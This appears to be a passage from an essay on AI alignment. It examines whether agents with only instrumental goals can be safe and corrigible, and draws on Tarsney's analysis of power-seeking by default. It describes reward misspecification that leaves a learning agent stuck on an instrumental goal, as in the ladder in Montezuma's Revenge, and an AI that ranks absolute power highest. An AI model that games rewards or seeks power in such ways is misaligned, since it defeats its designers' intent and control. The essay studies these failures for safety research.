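Max Harms, who has proposed training AI systems to be corrigible and to have no other goal, responded in the discussion of the instrumental-goals proposal. He agreed that an agent would want its own subgoals to accept correction. For example, an agent that earns money for some purpose has to be able to stop if earning it would ruin that purpose. But he thought this shows only that an agent wants its own parts to obey it. The chefs in the restaurant example cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and any two agents who know they share an end will give each other useful information, such as where the eggs are. Harms wanted to hear about the restaurant's owner, who keeps the chefs working towards something. He thought that if the restaurant doesn't need an owner, that is a big claim that should be explained.

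He predicted that an agent without terminal goals would be fairly easy to make and would convert the universe into "batteries/black holes, computers, and robots". He saw no reason why it would respect agents with other ends, and asked whether he would get to spend money that the agent had in its pocket.

The reply was that Harms was picturing a separate agent that collects useful things, whereas the proposal was about limits on how to pursue any goal. Those limits would rule out turning matter into batteries if doing so would spoil many different kinds of plans. The agent might still build batteries on a huge scale, but only in a way that left other plans intact and made the batteries easy for others to use.

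Harms accepted that he had misunderstood, and restated the idea. There are two ways to stop a subgoal from damaging the thing it is for: checking each step against the final purpose, or taking only small, local, reversible steps. An agent with no terminal goals has no final purpose to check against, so it would have to use the second method. Harms expected this to work badly, because such constraints usually either miss some clever harm or prevent the agent from doing anything. He also noted that a corrigible agent, as he understands it, can ask the person in charge when it is unsure, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's agent needn't have anyone in charge.

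Another participant suggested using prices instead of fixed limits. A planner with thousands of robots could set internal prices for robot-hours, iron ore, noise and pollution, and charge each subgoal for what it uses. Corrigibility would then be something like respect for property. This avoids paralysis because the agent can still use things up when they are worth the price.

But prices within a plan depend on what the plan is for. Suppose an oven is free for six hours. A cake takes two hours and earns 30, a loaf takes one hour and earns 10, and there are orders for only two cakes. The best plan is two cakes and two loaves, which earn 80. With a seventh hour the kitchen could bake another loaf, so an extra hour of oven time is worth 10. If nobody wanted cakes or loaves, the oven time and the flour would be worth nothing, just as every state's value fell to zero when we removed the rewards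 from the chain of means. An agent without ends could copy its prices from the people around it, but those prices would depend on the people's ends, and somebody would have to decide which people count.

### Squirrels, cockroaches and enemies

An agent that protects what most agents need may not protect what a particular kind of creature needs. One participant in the discussion remembered a camping trip on which a friend played loud dance music in the woods at night. The others thought it did no harm because there was nobody around for hundreds of metres, but the participant worried about the squirrels and pigeons asleep in the trees. Someone else pointed out that a chef's good habits do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches, and that humans might be in the cockroaches' position with a powerful AI system. The same participant thought the proposal could still make the designers'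 job easier, because they might be able to specify an agent's goals much less precisely.

Even people who share an end should sometimes get in each other's way. For example, a restaurant may have to close for renovation, which keeps the chefs from cooking for a while.

A more serious problem is that subgoals stop being friendly when somebody is trying to defeat them. One participant thought the argument failed for law enforcement and war. An army that bombs its enemy's factories also destroys much else, and it can hardly announce its plans in advance. A defender of the proposal answered that an agent could still do research on AI safety, where it would face much less opposition. That may be true, but it's a much narrower claim than the original, and an agent that held anything valuable would probably have to guard it from somebody.

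Another comment explains the chef's behaviour without assuming that instrumental goals are friendly in themselves. The restaurant's success depends on many subgoals, and none is important enough to override the others. The cake gets only two hours in the oven because the restaurant also needs bread. If this is right, the higher goal keeps the subgoals in balance, and without it the chef might have no reason to limit the resources spent on the cake.

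Wentworth and Lorell offered the idea as a starting point and listed what was missing, chiefly an exact account of what an instrumental goal is, including its unstated limits. They suggested choosing a class of optimisation problems and a way to break each problem into subproblems, then checking some examples for such limits and writing down any that appear. The next steps would be to repeat this for other classes, look for a pattern, and try to show that it is the right one. They also suggested an experiment in which a system trains alongside many copies of itself on shared tasks. Writers on AI safety still refer to the proposal, including in the 2026 discussion of managed and unmanaged goals.

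### Stuck at the top of the ladder

The experiment would need a way to train an agent to want something as a means. Designers usually train agents with rewards, and rewarding a means can go badly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies this problem in AI systems that learn what people want from their choices. For example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream because they are healthier. An assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables will cook them more often, when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

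The model has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward $M$. At each step, the agent can stay or try to move on. An attempt to move succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ from the common state, and always succeeds from the instrumental goal, which leads to the terminal goal. After one step at the terminal goal, the agent must return to the common state. The agent maximizes its average reward per step, without discounting.

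An agent that always tries to move spends an average of $1/\epsilon$ steps in the common state on each round, and one step in each of the others. Its average reward is

$$\frac{M-1}{1/\epsilon+2}=\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon},$$

which is the best possible. The worst possible average is −1, which the agent gets if it goes to the instrumental goal and stays there.

Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a small positive reward, $M/20$. With $M=20$, that is a reward of 1 instead of −1. What happens depends on how long it takes to leave the common state:

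| average steps in the common state | 15 | 100 |
|---|---|---|
| true reward per step, always moving | 1.12 | 0.19 |
| mistaken reward per step, always moving | 1.24 | 0.21 |
| mistaken reward per step, staying at the instrumental goal | 1 | 1 |

The agent still does what the designer wanted if the wait is 15 steps, but if the wait is 100 steps, it stays at the instrumental goal and gets a true reward of −1 at every step. With a mistaken reward of $M/20$, this happens whenever $\epsilon$ is below 1/19, however large $M$ is.

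Marklund and colleagues were mainly interested in one source of such mistakes, which is confusing a state's reward with its value. When the average wait is 100 steps, the terminal goal is worth 19.8 more than the common state, counting everything that follows, and the instrumental goal is worth 18.6 more. So the two goals have very different rewards but almost the same value. They represent a confusion of degree $\beta$ by the mixture

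$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1, the instrumental goal gets 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6 = 0.96, and the agent stays there. In this example, any $\beta$ above about 0.06 is enough to keep it there. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, the agent does as badly as possible if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

Ng, Harada and Russell's method of rewarding progress avoids this problem because, without discounting, the agent gets no extra reward for staying where it is. The confused reward adds the value of the instrumental goal again at every step.

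A common way of learning rewards can produce complete confusion. People see two short stretches of behaviour and choose the better one, and the learning method assumes they choose by adding up the rewards in each. But people also care about where each stretch leaves the agent. If both stretches are a single step from the same state, people who choose this way are comparing the values of the states where the steps end, and the method records those values as rewards. Marklund and colleagues proved that with enough comparisons of this kind, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. In their model, if the average wait is 100 steps, the agent then gets −1 per step whenever $M$ is above about 1.01. With longer stretches, the method learns a mixture of reward and value. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a method designed to avoid the confusion. It scores a stretch by its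 rewards plus the value of its last state, and learns both the rewards and the values from people's choices.

Something similar has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained with learned rewards went to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for longer periods. If the system earns a reward for each short success, and nothing more once the patient is cured and leaves, it may never get beyond the short exercises. The theorem covers only the three-state model, but Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can easily linger in a valuable state with little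 reward of its own.

Wentworth and Lorell would no doubt say that the agent on the ladder has a silly terminal goal, so it isn't what they want to build. That objection is fair, but a human player leaves the top rung because they want the key, so anyone who trains an agent without terminal goals has to give it another reason to leave.

### Useful for any purpose

Perhaps the agent could leave the top rung because other positions are more useful, whatever one's goals are. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines how far we can rank positions in this way. Its agents make a series of choices, interspersed with chance events, and end up at one of a finite number of outcomes. They maximise expected utility, but we don't know their utilities. We assume only that every outcome is as likely as any other to have a given utility, that we can't rule out any range of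 utilities, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. Tarsney excludes indifferent agents because they have "in effect, no final goals" and hardly seem to be agents.

So his results apply to agents whose ends are unknown, and don't imply that an agent with no ends would seek power. An indifferent agent has no more use for batteries than for anything else. If Harms's agent collects them, it must value batteries, or something it can do with them, as an end in itself.

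Tarsney measures power by the set of lotteries over outcomes that an agent could bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with unknown ends is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will give something up or take some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. Free information and all-purpose resources such as money fit too, with some idealisation. Tarsney also found that the agent is more likely to choose the larger set in some cases where the two sets concern different outcomes. The larger set must still extend beyond the smaller one in every direction after we relabel the outcomes.

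Most real choices leave some possibilities open and close others, and then the comparison can fail. Suppose a kitchen serves each guest one of four dishes at random. One voucher lets a guest strike out a dish, so that each of the others has a chance of 1/3. Another lets a guest raise the chance of one dish to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6. An easy guest likes every dish but one, while a fussy guest likes only one. If a dish the guest likes is worth 1 and any other dish is worth 0, the vouchers are worth:

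| | strike out a dish | favour a dish |
|---|---|---|
| easy guest | 1 | 5/6 |
| fussy guest | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A chef who can leave only one voucher for the next guest needs to know whether guests are more often easy to please or fussy. The advice to keep the kitchen fit for any purpose clearly rules out smashing the plates, but it doesn't settle which voucher to leave. Tarsney uses a choice with this structure to prove that no complete ranking of positions can be right for every group of agents that fits his assumptions.

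One participant in the discussion suggested teaching an AI system that its goals serve a higher purpose it can't be sure about. If the system must act before it learns anything about this purpose, and every outcome is equally likely to be the desired one, then all outcomes have the same expected utility and it has no reason to prefer any. If it expects to learn the purpose before acting, it has a reason to keep its options open and to listen. This design is more promising, but the agent now has a terminal goal, which is to achieve the purpose once it learns what that is.

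According to Tarsney, the ranking is most informative when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no position is better, whatever the agent wants. An agent that ranked its own positions by their usefulness for any purpose would therefore put absolute power at the top, which is close to what Harms predicted.

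Wentworth and Lorell's agent is also supposed to protect other people's options, and sometimes it can protect everyone's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that they would accept any toppings that one of them suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. But if they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person can get their choice only if the others can't prevent it. The agent then has to decide whose options to protect. It can't decide by asking what is useful for most purposes, because control over the pizza is equally useful to all of them.
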